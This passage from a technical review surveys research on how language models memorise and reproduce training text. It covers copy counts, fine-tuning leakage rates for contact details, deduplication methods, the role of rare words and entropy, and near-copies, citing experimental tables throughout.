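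The items with zero copies are matched controls because the team chose at random which items to leave out. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how often a randomly chosen inserted item was more predictable to the model than a randomly chosen control. With no memorisation, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

| Copies | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Exam questions |
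|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy in 500 billion tokens had only a slight effect, but with 64 copies the model almost always favoured the inserted item. Because the number of copies was assigned at random, this is strong evidence that repetition causes memorisation. These figures measure memorisation, not extraction.

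On nearly every test, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less at a given copy count than the model trained on 100 billion. With 256 copies, a passage appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one, so the model trained on the larger corpus sees about five times as much other text between copies. The result agrees with the earlier experiments on artificial tasks, in which models learned less when the gaps between examples were longer.

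Wei and colleagues conclude that an item's frequency relative to corpus size determines the risk that a model memorises it. Their results show that corpus size matters, but they don't show that this ratio alone determines the risk. A direct test would keep the ratio fixed while changing the corpus size, for example by comparing 16 copies in 100 billion tokens with 80 copies in 500 billion.

Their experiments on timing show that the ratio of copies to corpus size cannot be the whole explanation. They trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, keeping the copy counts and corpus size the same but confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, the model had memorised more, and more could be extracted, than when the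 copies were spread throughout training.

Across checkpoints from these runs, models forgot inserted text if no further copies appeared. Forgetting is probably not the only reason timing matters, because Huang, Yang and Potts found that later checkpoints memorise new passages more readily. When a passage appears near the end of training, the model is more capable and has less time left to forget it.

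Wei and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books, inserted at the same rates. The 1-billion-parameter models memorised both kinds about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised the popular ones only slightly better. The researchers had expected a larger difference, because other pages in the corpus are more likely to discuss a popular book. The result makes it more plausible that famous books are easier to extract from commercial models mainly because the training data contains more copies of them, although the Hubble models are smaller than commercial models and were trained on much less text.

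### Email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many copies of an email address or phone number make it extractable in this setting. They fine-tuned four small models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, including VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy.

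The dataset had 75,000 ordinary examples for three tasks. The team added 800 different addresses and phone numbers, each copied 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, for 8,450 more examples in total. Each added example gave the text before the address or number and asked the model to complete it. After training, the team repeated the request and counted an extraction if the right value appeared anywhere in the model's greedy output. The table shows the average extraction rate over three training runs without privacy protection.

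| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

At 10 copies, an attacker would recover more than half of the values from Llama and Gemma 2 but almost none from Gemma 3 and VaultGemma. Llama and Gemma 2 first passed half at that number, although Gemma 2 was already close at five copies. Gemma 3 passed half at 50 copies, and VaultGemma never did.

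Different addresses and numbers had different copy counts, so the groups could have differed by chance. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 again with the same 50 values at five different counts. The average extraction rate was 0 per cent with one copy, 36 per cent with five, 90 per cent with 10, 95 per cent with 20 and 98 per cent with 50. Of the 50 values, 49 were safe at the low count but extractable at 50 copies. This is the most direct evidence that copying causes extraction, because the values were the same at every count.

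These counts are for one pass through the data. Training made three passes, so a value with 10 copies appeared about 30 times, and one with 50 copies about 150 times.

Ten copies also make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning dataset than of a pretraining corpus. In this experiment, a value with 10 copies accounted for about one in 8,300 examples, which is above the higher of the two rates that Huang, Yang and Potts used. The copies also came at the end of training, when the Hubble experiments suggest they have the most effect. One of the three tasks was to find and return personal information in a text, so the models had practised writing out addresses and numbers. By comparison, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 0.7 per cent of email addresses with 6 to 13 copies in the Pile. The fine-tuning curves are therefore poor guides to what happens in pretraining.

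### Models trained on deduplicated text

If duplicates in the training data cause extraction, removing them should reduce it. Lee and colleagues tested this by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens.

To find repeated strings, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Strings with the same beginning are next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours instead of every pair of passages.

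For near-duplicate documents, they estimated the overlap between the sets of five-token runs in two documents:

overlap = runs in both documents / runs in either document

An approximate method called MinHash picks out likely pairs without comparing all of them. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a pair with overlap s becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents are flagged as a possible match is 99.5 per cent for an overlap of 0.8, 30 per cent for 0.7 and less than 2 per cent for 0.6. The team then removed a document only if a more exact comparison confirmed the match. Two pages built on the same template can therefore both remain in the dataset if enough of their details differ.

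The team had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token string from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14. Kandpal and colleagues found a larger reduction when they compared the original model with the one trained without repeated strings. A million texts from the original model contained 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from the training data, while a million from the second model contained 68,090, about 20 times fewer. The two results are compatible because the first measures the share of copied tokens and the second counts distinct, longer sequences.

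The deduplicated models were no worse at predicting text, and were better on Wikipedia, so a general loss of ability does not explain why they copied less.

Deduplication looked less effective when Carlini and colleagues prompted the same models with prefixes. They grouped the test strings by their number of copies in the original C4. For strings with fewer than 35 copies, deduplication lowered the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. It did not help for strings with more than about 100 copies, and those with at least 408 were still significantly more extractable than any group with fewer copies.

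This is surprising, because the original count should no longer matter once the exact copies are gone. Carlini and colleagues suggest that deduplication missed many near-copies, which is likely for templates and licences with small variations. The text may also be so formulaic that a model can predict it from similar passages. A matched control could help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one for these strings. In either case, the kind of text, rather than exact copies, explains part of the relationship between natural copy counts and extraction.

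Meta trained its OPT family of models on a deduplicated dataset that includes only parts of the Pile and adds other sources. The version with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. This is consistent with a large effect of deduplication, but Carlini and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from deduplication and how much from the other changes to the data.

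### Why there is no universal threshold

Adding exact copies of a string to the training text makes a model more likely to reproduce it, and removing copies usually makes the model less likely to do so. But there is no fixed number of copies at which extraction becomes possible, because the effect of each copy depends on the rest of the training process.

VaultGemma's apparent resistance to leaking came from the training settings, not from a lasting benefit of its private pretraining. In their main comparison, Noor and colleagues used the same basic settings for all four models, and VaultGemma leaked none of the values with 10 copies. In a separate test, they chose settings for each model according to its performance on the three tasks, and VaultGemma leaked 96 per cent of the values with 10 copies. Gemma 3's rate for values with 10 copies rose from 1 to 94 per cent, and it leaked 30 per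 cent of the values with only one copy.

Developers can also move the threshold with gradient clipping, which limits how strongly any single example can change the model. In the main comparison, Llama first leaked at least half of the values at 50 copies with clipping, rather than at 10. But clipping made Gemma 3 leak 83 per cent of the values at 50 copies, up from 62 per cent. When the team added random noise to the clipped adjustments, which makes the fine-tuning differentially private, they extracted none of the values from any model, even with 50 copies. The noise also reduced Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference to 47 per cent, from 81 per cent with clipping alone.

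The threshold also depends on how memorisation is measured. The Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens predicted inserted Wikipedia passages measurably better than controls at four copies, but reproduced them verbatim more often than controls only at 16. For biographies with 16 copies, the same model supplied missing details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised some details, such as email addresses and occupations, differently from others in the same biography, although all had the same number of copies.

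A string's copy count, and so its place in the frequency tail, therefore cannot show by itself whether the string is extractable. Among the fine-tuned models, extraction rates for strings with 10 copies ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. The count is more informative within a single training run, because most other conditions are the same for every string.

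## Whether rare words make a string easier to memorise

Strings that appear equally often in the training text can contain words of very different frequency, and studies seem to disagree about whether rare words make a string easier to memorise. One small model memorised the documents with the rarest words most strongly, while other models better memorised text made of common words or word parts. Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. Training can raise the probability of a string of rare words more than it does for a string of common words, yet still leave the rare-word string far less likely to appear in the model's output.

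### Documents with the rarest words

The main evidence that rare words help comes from the 20-million-parameter model that could reproduce a run of Japanese words from a single token. To measure how rare the words in each training sequence were, *How much do language models memorize?* uses a version of TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Search engines use the standard version to find words that are frequent in one document but rare in the rest of a collection. This version is an average over the words w in a sequence d:

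score(d) = (1/|d|) × Σ log(|D| / n(w))

Here |d| is the number of words in the sequence, |D| is the number of sequences in the training set, and n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in that set. With 65,536 sequences and logarithms to base 2, a word that occurs 65,536 times adds 0 to the sum and a word that occurs once adds 16. A sequence with equal numbers of both kinds of word has a score of 8.

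Memorisation rose with the rarity score, and 17 of the 20 most strongly memorised sequences contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, although the training set was mostly English. Differences in copy count cannot explain this result, because the researchers had removed all duplicates.

The measure of memorisation was how many fewer bits the model needed to encode a string than a reference model trained on much more text. The number of bits needed is −log₂ of the string's probability under the model, so a string with a probability of one in 1,024 needs 10 bits.

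saving = cost under the reference model − cost under the better of the two models

The saving is zero if the reference model predicts the sequence at least as well, and it can never exceed the number of bits the reference model needs to encode the sequence. For example, the saving can be at most 150 bits for an English sentence that needs 150 bits, but up to 400 for a Japanese sentence that needs 400. Sequences with rare words usually need more bits under the reference model, so part of the correlation follows from this limit.

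The correlation also covers only sequences with a positive saving, so it does not show how many sequences with rare words the model failed to memorise. The published scores are also inconsistent with the formula, which cannot give a value above about 18 for a dataset of this size. The scores listed for the 20 rarest sequences run from 55,014 to 78,554. Leaving out the logarithm would produce numbers that large. It would also make a word that occurs once count 1,000 times as much as a word that occurs 1,000 times, so a few words that occur only once could determine a sequence's rank. Even among those 20 sequences, memorisation varied from 0.19 for a Greek quotation from the Gospel of Mark to 2.98 for a Japanese hostel advertisement.

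### Probability, gain and exact reproduction

A string's final probability, p₁, is the probability that the trained model gives it. The gain from training compares p₁ with p₀, the probability from a similar model that never trained on the string:

gain in bits = log₂(p₁ / p₀) = cost without training on the string − cost with it

Whether a model reproduces a string exactly depends on the string's final probability, p₁, and the decoding method, not directly on the gain. With sampling, reproducing the string takes 1/p₁ attempts on average.

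Suppose two 50-token continuations appear equally often in the training data, one with common words and one with rare words. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without training on the string | 100 bits | 300 bits |
| Cost after training on it | 10 bits | 60 bits |
| Gain | 90 bits | 240 bits |
| Average number of samples needed | about 1,000 | about 10^18 |

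The rare-word string gains more than twice as many bits as the common-word string, so it would count as more strongly memorised in a study that ranks strings by gain. But at 1,000 attempts a second, sampling would take about 37 million years to produce it, compared with about a second for the common-word string. Greedy decoding would probably fail too, because the rare-word string's tokens have a typical probability of 44 per cent after training (1.2 bits per token), and at some point another token is likely to rank higher. The typical probability for the common-word string is 87 per cent.

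The common-word string started at only 100 bits, so it could not have gained 240. It gained more as a percentage of its starting value, at 90 per cent against 80 per cent for the rare-word string. Which string ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the gain is measured in bits or percentages.

Real models also show gain on text they do not reproduce. In some experiments in *How much do language models memorize?*, a test based on prediction error separated training text from unseen text with a score of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5, although the extraction rate was zero. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar disagreement between measures. With one fixed threshold for recall, models appeared to have memorised nothing in a high-entropy language (one whose text is hard to predict) and nearly everything in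 a low-entropy one.

### Common words and prediction error

Prediction error was lower for common words in an experiment by Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*. They trained families of models that differed only in how strongly training rewarded confident predictions. The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, was a mixture:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

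The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the ordinary odds between them are about 2.7 to 1, but the sharpened odds are about 22,000 to 1. The penalty for ranking the wrong token first is therefore much larger. The setting α controls the weight of this penalty, and α = 0 is ordinary training.

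Zhang and Emami divided sequences from the training text into three equal groups by average token frequency. They gave GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) the first 32 tokens of each sequence and measured its loss on the next 16. A lower loss means the model gave the true text a higher probability.

| Tokens in the sequence | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
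| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

These losses use natural logarithms, so a fall of 7.07 makes a typical rare continuation about 1,200 times as probable as it was before, and a fall of 5.19 makes a frequent one about 180 times as probable. As in the worked example, the rare continuations improved more but remained less probable. At α = 0.8, the frequent ones were still about 12 times as probable as the rare ones.

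However, both models trained on the same text and only the training loss differed, so the improvement is not the gain defined above. Zhang and Emami did not report losses for unseen sequences in each frequency group, so sharpening may have made the model better at predicting rare tokens in general. They also did not hold copy count fixed. In a separate test on sequences that occurred only once, loss fell as α rose, but they did not divide those sequences by word frequency.

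Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. Their table is more direct evidence that frequent sequences are easier to predict, but the middle-frequency group, not the most frequent one, has the lowest loss at both settings.

The rarity score in *Memory Dial* also emphasises different words from the TF-IDF version, because an average of raw frequencies depends mainly on the most common tokens. In Norvig's count of English books, "the" occurs 38 times as often as "no", so one extra "the" raises the average far more than a rare surname lowers it. A sentence with several uses of "the" and one very rare name could therefore count as frequent in *Memory Dial* and as rare in the study of the 20-million-parameter model.

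### The entropy-memorisation law

Another proposed link between a string's tokens and its memorisation uses entropy instead of rarity. In *Entropy-Memorization Law*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo models 100 tokens of training text and compared the next 50 tokens of output with the original. (They are a different team from the Huang, Yang and Potts who inserted new passages into Pythia's training data.) The distance between output and original is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, from 0 for a perfect copy to a maximum of 50.

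They calculated the entropy of each true continuation from the tokens in it:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the continuation's tokens that are x. A continuation that repeats one token has an entropy of 0, and one with 50 tokens, all different, has an entropy of 5.6 bits. In OLMo 1B, more varied continuations tended to be further from an exact copy. The correlation between entropy and distance was 0.581 for individual continuations, so entropy explained about a third of the variation in distance.

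The "law" appeared only when Huang and colleagues grouped the continuations by distance and calculated the entropy of each group's tokens. The correlation across groups was 0.972 for OLMo 1B and 0.945 for OLMo 2 7B. This correlation cannot predict whether a model will reproduce a particular string, because assigning the string to a group requires first measuring how well the model reproduces it.

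Some of the pattern may also come from how varied the groups were. The perfectly reproduced group for OLMo 2 7B contained only about 64 distinct tokens, which limits its entropy to about 6 bits. It must therefore contain very few continuations or very repetitive ones.

Huang and colleagues also fitted a line to text outside the training data of OLMo 2 7B, and found that entropy rose by 0.155 bits for each extra token of distance, compared with 0.142 for training text. The slope on unseen text must reflect general predictability, so the similar slope on training text is weak evidence about memorisation. The slopes differed more in Pythia 6.9B, at 0.251 for unseen text and 0.091 for training text, and the team proposed using such differences to detect whether a model was trained on a dataset.

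A revised version, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (2026), calls the relationship a "linearity" and extends it to more models, with correlations above 0.9 for the pooled groups. But using the compression rate from zlib, a standard file-compression program, instead of entropy gave a correlation of only −0.264 for pooled groups in OLMo 2 7B. A general connection between compressible text and memorisation should not depend so heavily on the measure of compressibility.

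A more basic limitation of the formula is that the entropy of a single string measures how varied its tokens are, not how often they occur elsewhere. Fifty different rare words have the same entropy as fifty different common words if each word is one token. Pooling strings adds some information about frequency, but it also mixes strings with different copy counts.

### Unique strings made from common parts

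In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings that each occurred once, so copy count did not vary. A diffusion model starts with random symbols and revises the whole string over many steps, whereas the usual kind of language model predicts one token at a time.

An artificial grammar generated the strings. It replaced a starting symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaced each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the string had 16 symbols. Each symbol had four possible replacement pairs. In one chosen round, the team made some pairs more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. With an exponent of 2, for example, the four pairs would be used about 70, 18, 8 and 4 per cent of the time. The grammar allowed 6.44 billion different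 strings, so the training set contained only a tiny fraction of them.

At intervals during training, the team generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings made from common replacements appeared earlier on average. The models also reproduced parts of training strings before whole ones, starting with the most common parts.

Luck explains little of this in the main experiment. If all valid strings were equally likely, 100,000 outputs would contain about 0.3 matches with the training set. Only two replacements per string had unequal frequencies, which could raise this to five at most. However, just before memorisation began, the models started to produce common parts even more often than they occurred in the training data. This bias alone would make strings built from those parts appear sooner. First appearance in the output therefore measures how readily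 a model produces a string and does not show which strings gained most from training.

Each whole string was unique, but its common parts occurred in many other strings, so the result is closer to the effect of near-copies than to an effect of common words alone. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the same order with celebrity photographs, where a diffusion model reproduced faces with common attributes earlier than faces with rare ones. They leave open whether models that predict the next token do the same.

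### Complexity within bands of copy count

Some evidence on standard language models comes from *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025), which compared passages from the Pile that had similar numbers of copies. Arnold measured each passage's complexity by its intrinsic dimension. Another language model, BERT, represents every token as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions are needed to describe the resulting cloud of points. A website's privacy policy scored 2.08, and a description of hippos, crocodiles and small boats around the town of Nkhata Bay scored 9.07.

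Among passages with 1 to 9 copies, GPT-Neo models and the related six-billion-parameter model reproduced complex passages less often than simple ones. With 10 to 99 copies, the larger models still reproduced complex passages less often, but small models reproduced them slightly more often. With 100 to 999 copies, complexity made almost no difference.

If complex passages tend to contain rarer words, these results suggest that rare words make exact reproduction harder when a passage has few copies and matter less when it has many. But intrinsic dimension is only an indirect measure of word rarity. The lowest band also groups passages that appear once with passages that appear nine times. If privacy policies and other boilerplate have more copies on average within that band, part of the apparent effect of complexity is due to duplication.

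### Random strings with equal exposure

Experiments with random strings had a different result. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models on strings of 1,024 random letters, with each letter being one token. The strings used between two and 26 different letters, and the models were trained on each string the same number of times, up to 100.

The models first learned which letters a string contained and guessed among them. At this stage they did better on strings made from two different letters, where a guess is right half the time, than on strings made from 26, where it is right about 4 per cent of the time. The ranking reversed as they learned the order of the letters, and they could predict the 13-letter and 26-letter strings perfectly before the others. Pythia 1B and Phi 2.7B did not fully learn the two-letter and four-letter strings within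 100 exposures.

Once a model knows which letters occur, a 1,024-character string drawn from two letters requires one bit per position, or 1,024 bits. A string of the same length drawn from 26 letters requires 4.7 bits per position, or about 4,800 bits. The 26-letter strings therefore had a larger gain, and they also reached exact recall sooner, unlike the rare-word string in the worked example.

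More varied text may be easier to recall because each position has a distinctive context. In a random two-letter string of this length, any given run of five letters occurs about 32 times, so the preceding five letters do not identify a position in the string. In a 26-letter string, a run of five almost never recurs. Speicher and colleagues got the same pattern when they used all 26 letters but made "a" much more common than the rest, so the pattern does not require changing the number of different letters.

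These experiments test unpredictability rather than word rarity, since single letters are common tokens. Familiarity seems to help when the text is closer to ordinary language. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), researchers had GPT-2 memorise messages by adjusting only a small number of free parameters. News was easiest, followed by biomedical text and then random words, which fits Huang, Yang and Potts's result with shuffled passages. The model has less to store for a news story because grammar and subject matter make part of it predictable, which they cannot do for random letters.

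### Rare words as cues

Rare words may help extraction when they are in the prompt, because they can help a model identify the passage, but hinder it when they are in the continuation, because the model has to produce them. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found some evidence that rare tokens act as cues. They compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M could complete exactly with 12,422 that it could not.

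The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. One head in an early layer stood out in several analyses of memorised paragraphs. Across paragraphs, it attended more to the rarest tokens in the prompt, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with the tokens' frequency rank. Replacing a single distinctive token could also disrupt recall. In one newsletter notice, changing "email" to a random token shortened the exact continuation by 45 tokens, although "email" was about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

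Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use that to look up the rest. The head's behaviour is consistent with this idea, but it does not show that paragraphs with more rare words are easier to memorise. They measured the correlation with frequency across all their paragraphs, including those the model could not complete, and did not match memorised and non-memorised paragraphs by copy count, which ranged up to 40,382.

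*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) also describes heads of this kind in translation models, where one head in the first layer points to the least frequent tokens in a sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66 per cent of sentences that contained a token outside the 500 most common. Rare words carry much of a sentence's specific meaning, so attending to them can be useful whether or not the model has memorised the text.

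### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies changed the frequency of a string's words while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by writing passages about imaginary places with invented names and training two models, with every passage inserted the same number of times in each model's training data. The name "Velmora", for example, would also appear in 10 other documents in the first model's data and in 10,000 in the second's. A second set of names would have the opposite frequencies, so that both models had the same amount of invented text overall. Each passage would be identical for both models, including how the tokeniser splits its rare words.

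The other documents would have to avoid the passages' wording, or they would act as near-copies. There should also be two versions of these documents, to vary how predictable the name is. In one, "Velmora" would always appear with the river and mountain range that the passage mentions, and in the other it would appear with random ones. Comparing the two would separate the effect of a familiar word from the effect of a familiar context.

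Copy counts should range from 0 to at least 100, because Arnold's results suggest that any effect shrinks as copies accumulate. The passages with no copies would show how well the model predicts such text before training on it, which is the baseline for calculating the gain. For every passage, the researchers would record the final probability, the gain and whether the model reproduced the text exactly, once with the invented name in the prompt and once with it only in the continuation.

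If the worked example generalises, passages with the rare name in the continuation would gain more bits but need more copies before the model reproduced them. If distinctive words make a passage easier to retrieve from the model, a rare name in the prompt would reduce the number of copies needed.

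## Strings that occur once and are still reproduced

A passage that occurs only once in the training text can still turn up word for word in a model's output. Such passages make up nearly a fifth of the long training passages in Comma's unprompted output, even though a single exposure had little effect on the Pythia and Hubble models. The passage may be so predictable that the model could have written it without having seen it. The training data may also contain near-copies that an exact count misses because they differ in a few tokens. Or the model may have memorised the passage after training on it once. The evidence is strongest for near-copies and weakest for memorisation from a single exposure.

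### Predictable text

A model can reproduce a training passage simply because the continuation is a stock phrase. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* proposes a test for this that is much cheaper than counterfactual memorisation, because it does not require other models trained without the passage. A continuation s counts as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

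P(s | p) > m

P(s | p) / P(s) > n

Here P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation s after its prefix p, and P(s) is its average probability after 5,000 random pieces of training text. Suppose a model gives "please let me know if you have any questions" a probability of 2 per cent after the text that precedes it in an email and 1 per cent after random text. The ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) is 2, so the preceding text hardly matters. A phone number with a probability of 2 per cent after its owner's name and one in a billion after random text has a ratio of 20 million.

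The team set m at 0.01 for four-token continuations and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. A continuation at the first limit would take about 100 samples to appear, and one at the second about 10,000. To set n, they split stock texts such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" in half and took the average ratio. As a check, they compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation for 50 passages and found a correlation of 0.71.

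In the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55 and 90 per cent of the continuations that met the first condition failed the second. The 90 per cent figure is for four-token names of people, places and organisations. In a set of 1,000 sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40 per cent failed, which is more surprising because their continuations were 50 tokens long.

These percentages may overstate how much of the text is common, because a low score does not always indicate common text. For example, one published continuation with a low score, 1.55, is part of a hockey report that names the player Brooks Laich. If the score compares the probabilities of whole continuations, the model was almost as likely to produce this text after a random passage as after the start of the report. If the score is instead an average per token, the true prefix made the 50-token continuation about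 3 billion times as likely.

The test can also count a string as memorised when it isn't. A model can continue "48, 49, 50" with "51, 52, 53" without having memorised anything, but this string could pass the test because the continuation is much less likely after random text.

### Comparison with unseen text

Matched controls avoid both problems, because they show directly how often a model completes similar text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, give every passage a score, which can be the probability of its continuation or simply whether greedy decoding reproduces it. They then rank each training passage among the controls:

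p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If four of 5,000 controls score at least as high as a training passage, its p-value is 5/5,001, or 0.1 per cent. Researchers set in advance the largest p-value they will accept. If the controls are comparable, this threshold limits how often researchers label an unseen passage as memorised.

The team tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens. The table shows how often greedy decoding reproduced the continuation. For unseen passages, it gives the false-positive rates that the test can guarantee, which are slightly higher than the raw rates.

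| Length of continuation | Training passages | Unseen passages | Unseen rate as a share of training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The 50-token figure for unseen passages comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. The model therefore completed none of the unseen 50-token passages.

A long continuation is also much stronger evidence of memorisation when researchers use its probability as the score. Based on the controls, they set the threshold for ten-token continuations at a probability of 0.95, because the model assigned high probabilities to many unseen ones. For 50-token continuations, the threshold was about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, they found memorisation in 2.64 per cent of training passages with 50-token continuations and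 1.06 per cent with ten-token ones.

Both studies show that short matches are poor evidence of memorisation, but their results for long ones seem to conflict. By the prior-aware measure, about 40 per cent of the reproducible singletons are common text, yet OLMo 2 could not complete unseen 50-token passages. Different thresholds do not explain this, because almost none of the 50-token controls reached a probability of even one in 100,000, well below the prior-aware study's minimum of one in 10,000.

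The kind of text probably matters more, because the Pile contains code, licences and emails, which are often more formulaic than encyclopedia entries. The studies also measure different things. The prior-aware test compares a continuation with stock emails, but it does not check whether a model could produce that continuation without having trained on it. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to ordinary prose, and it suggests that predictability alone rarely produces 50 correct tokens.

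However, the Wikipedia test cannot show that one copy was enough for a model to reproduce a passage. Cooper and colleagues did not specifically select passages that occur once, and they treat a passage as part of the training data if the data contain a near-copy. Their test can rule out general predictability as the explanation for a match, but the match could still be due to many similar copies.

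### Text that models complete after its removal

Training a new model after removing every exact copy of a passage shows whether a model needs those copies to reproduce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these 50-token sequences and the largest 175,813.

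The team then deleted every exact copy of the completed sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40 per cent of those sequences. So a model's ability to complete a sequence that occurs only once in its training text does not show that it learned the sequence from that copy.

Many of the surviving sequences came from templates. One was a genealogy web page with questions about the origin, crest and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. Another page has the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. Deleting the McSweeney page leaves the wording on the other pages, so the model only has to copy the surname from the prompt. The team searched for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found them in every case.

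A stricter filter deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. Models trained after this filtering completed only about 1 per cent of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The large fall suggests that near-copies in the corpus, more than general predictability, had made the other sequences reproducible.

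The comparison is imperfect because the exact filter removed only 0.05 per cent of the training tokens, while the five-token filter removed 31 per cent. The five-token filter therefore deleted much text that had little to do with the sequences, and losing that text may explain some of the fall. The test also required only 25 correct tokens, half the usual number, so the share that survives exact deletion could be lower for longer continuations.

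Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to reproduce a text from altered copies alone. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, such as a blog post about a Google quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one experiment, they gave each token a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original text word for word. Each original token survived in about half of the versions, so the model could learn the full text. Models mostly failed to learn the text when it was cut into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens.

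Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues treated sequences as unseen even though the training data contained near-copies. Liu and colleagues also give near-copies as the main explanation for the completions, so the two groups mostly disagree about what it means for a text to be in the training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's completion of a text can be unreliable evidence that it trained on that exact text. Cooper and colleagues reply that the completion can still be evidence of memorisation, because a near-copy has nearly the same content. Both positions imply that counting exact copies can underestimate a model's exposure to a text.

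### How much a near-copy counts

A near-copy of a string can add most of the memorisation that an exact copy would. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 artificial strings of 100 tokens each into public-domain books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. Some runs used ten exact copies of each string, and others used one exact copy and nine near-copies with random tokens replaced. The score below is the chance that an inserted string ranks above a control string as likely training data, so guessing would give 0.50.

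| Versions of each string in the training data | Copy count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 1 | 0.59 |
| One exact copy and nine near-copies with 32 tokens replaced | 1 | 0.68 |
| One exact copy and nine near-copies with 4 tokens replaced | 1 | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 10 | 0.90 |

The strings in the first three rows each occur once, but their scores range from 0.59 to 0.87. The string with close near-copies is far more like a string with ten copies than like one with no near-copies.

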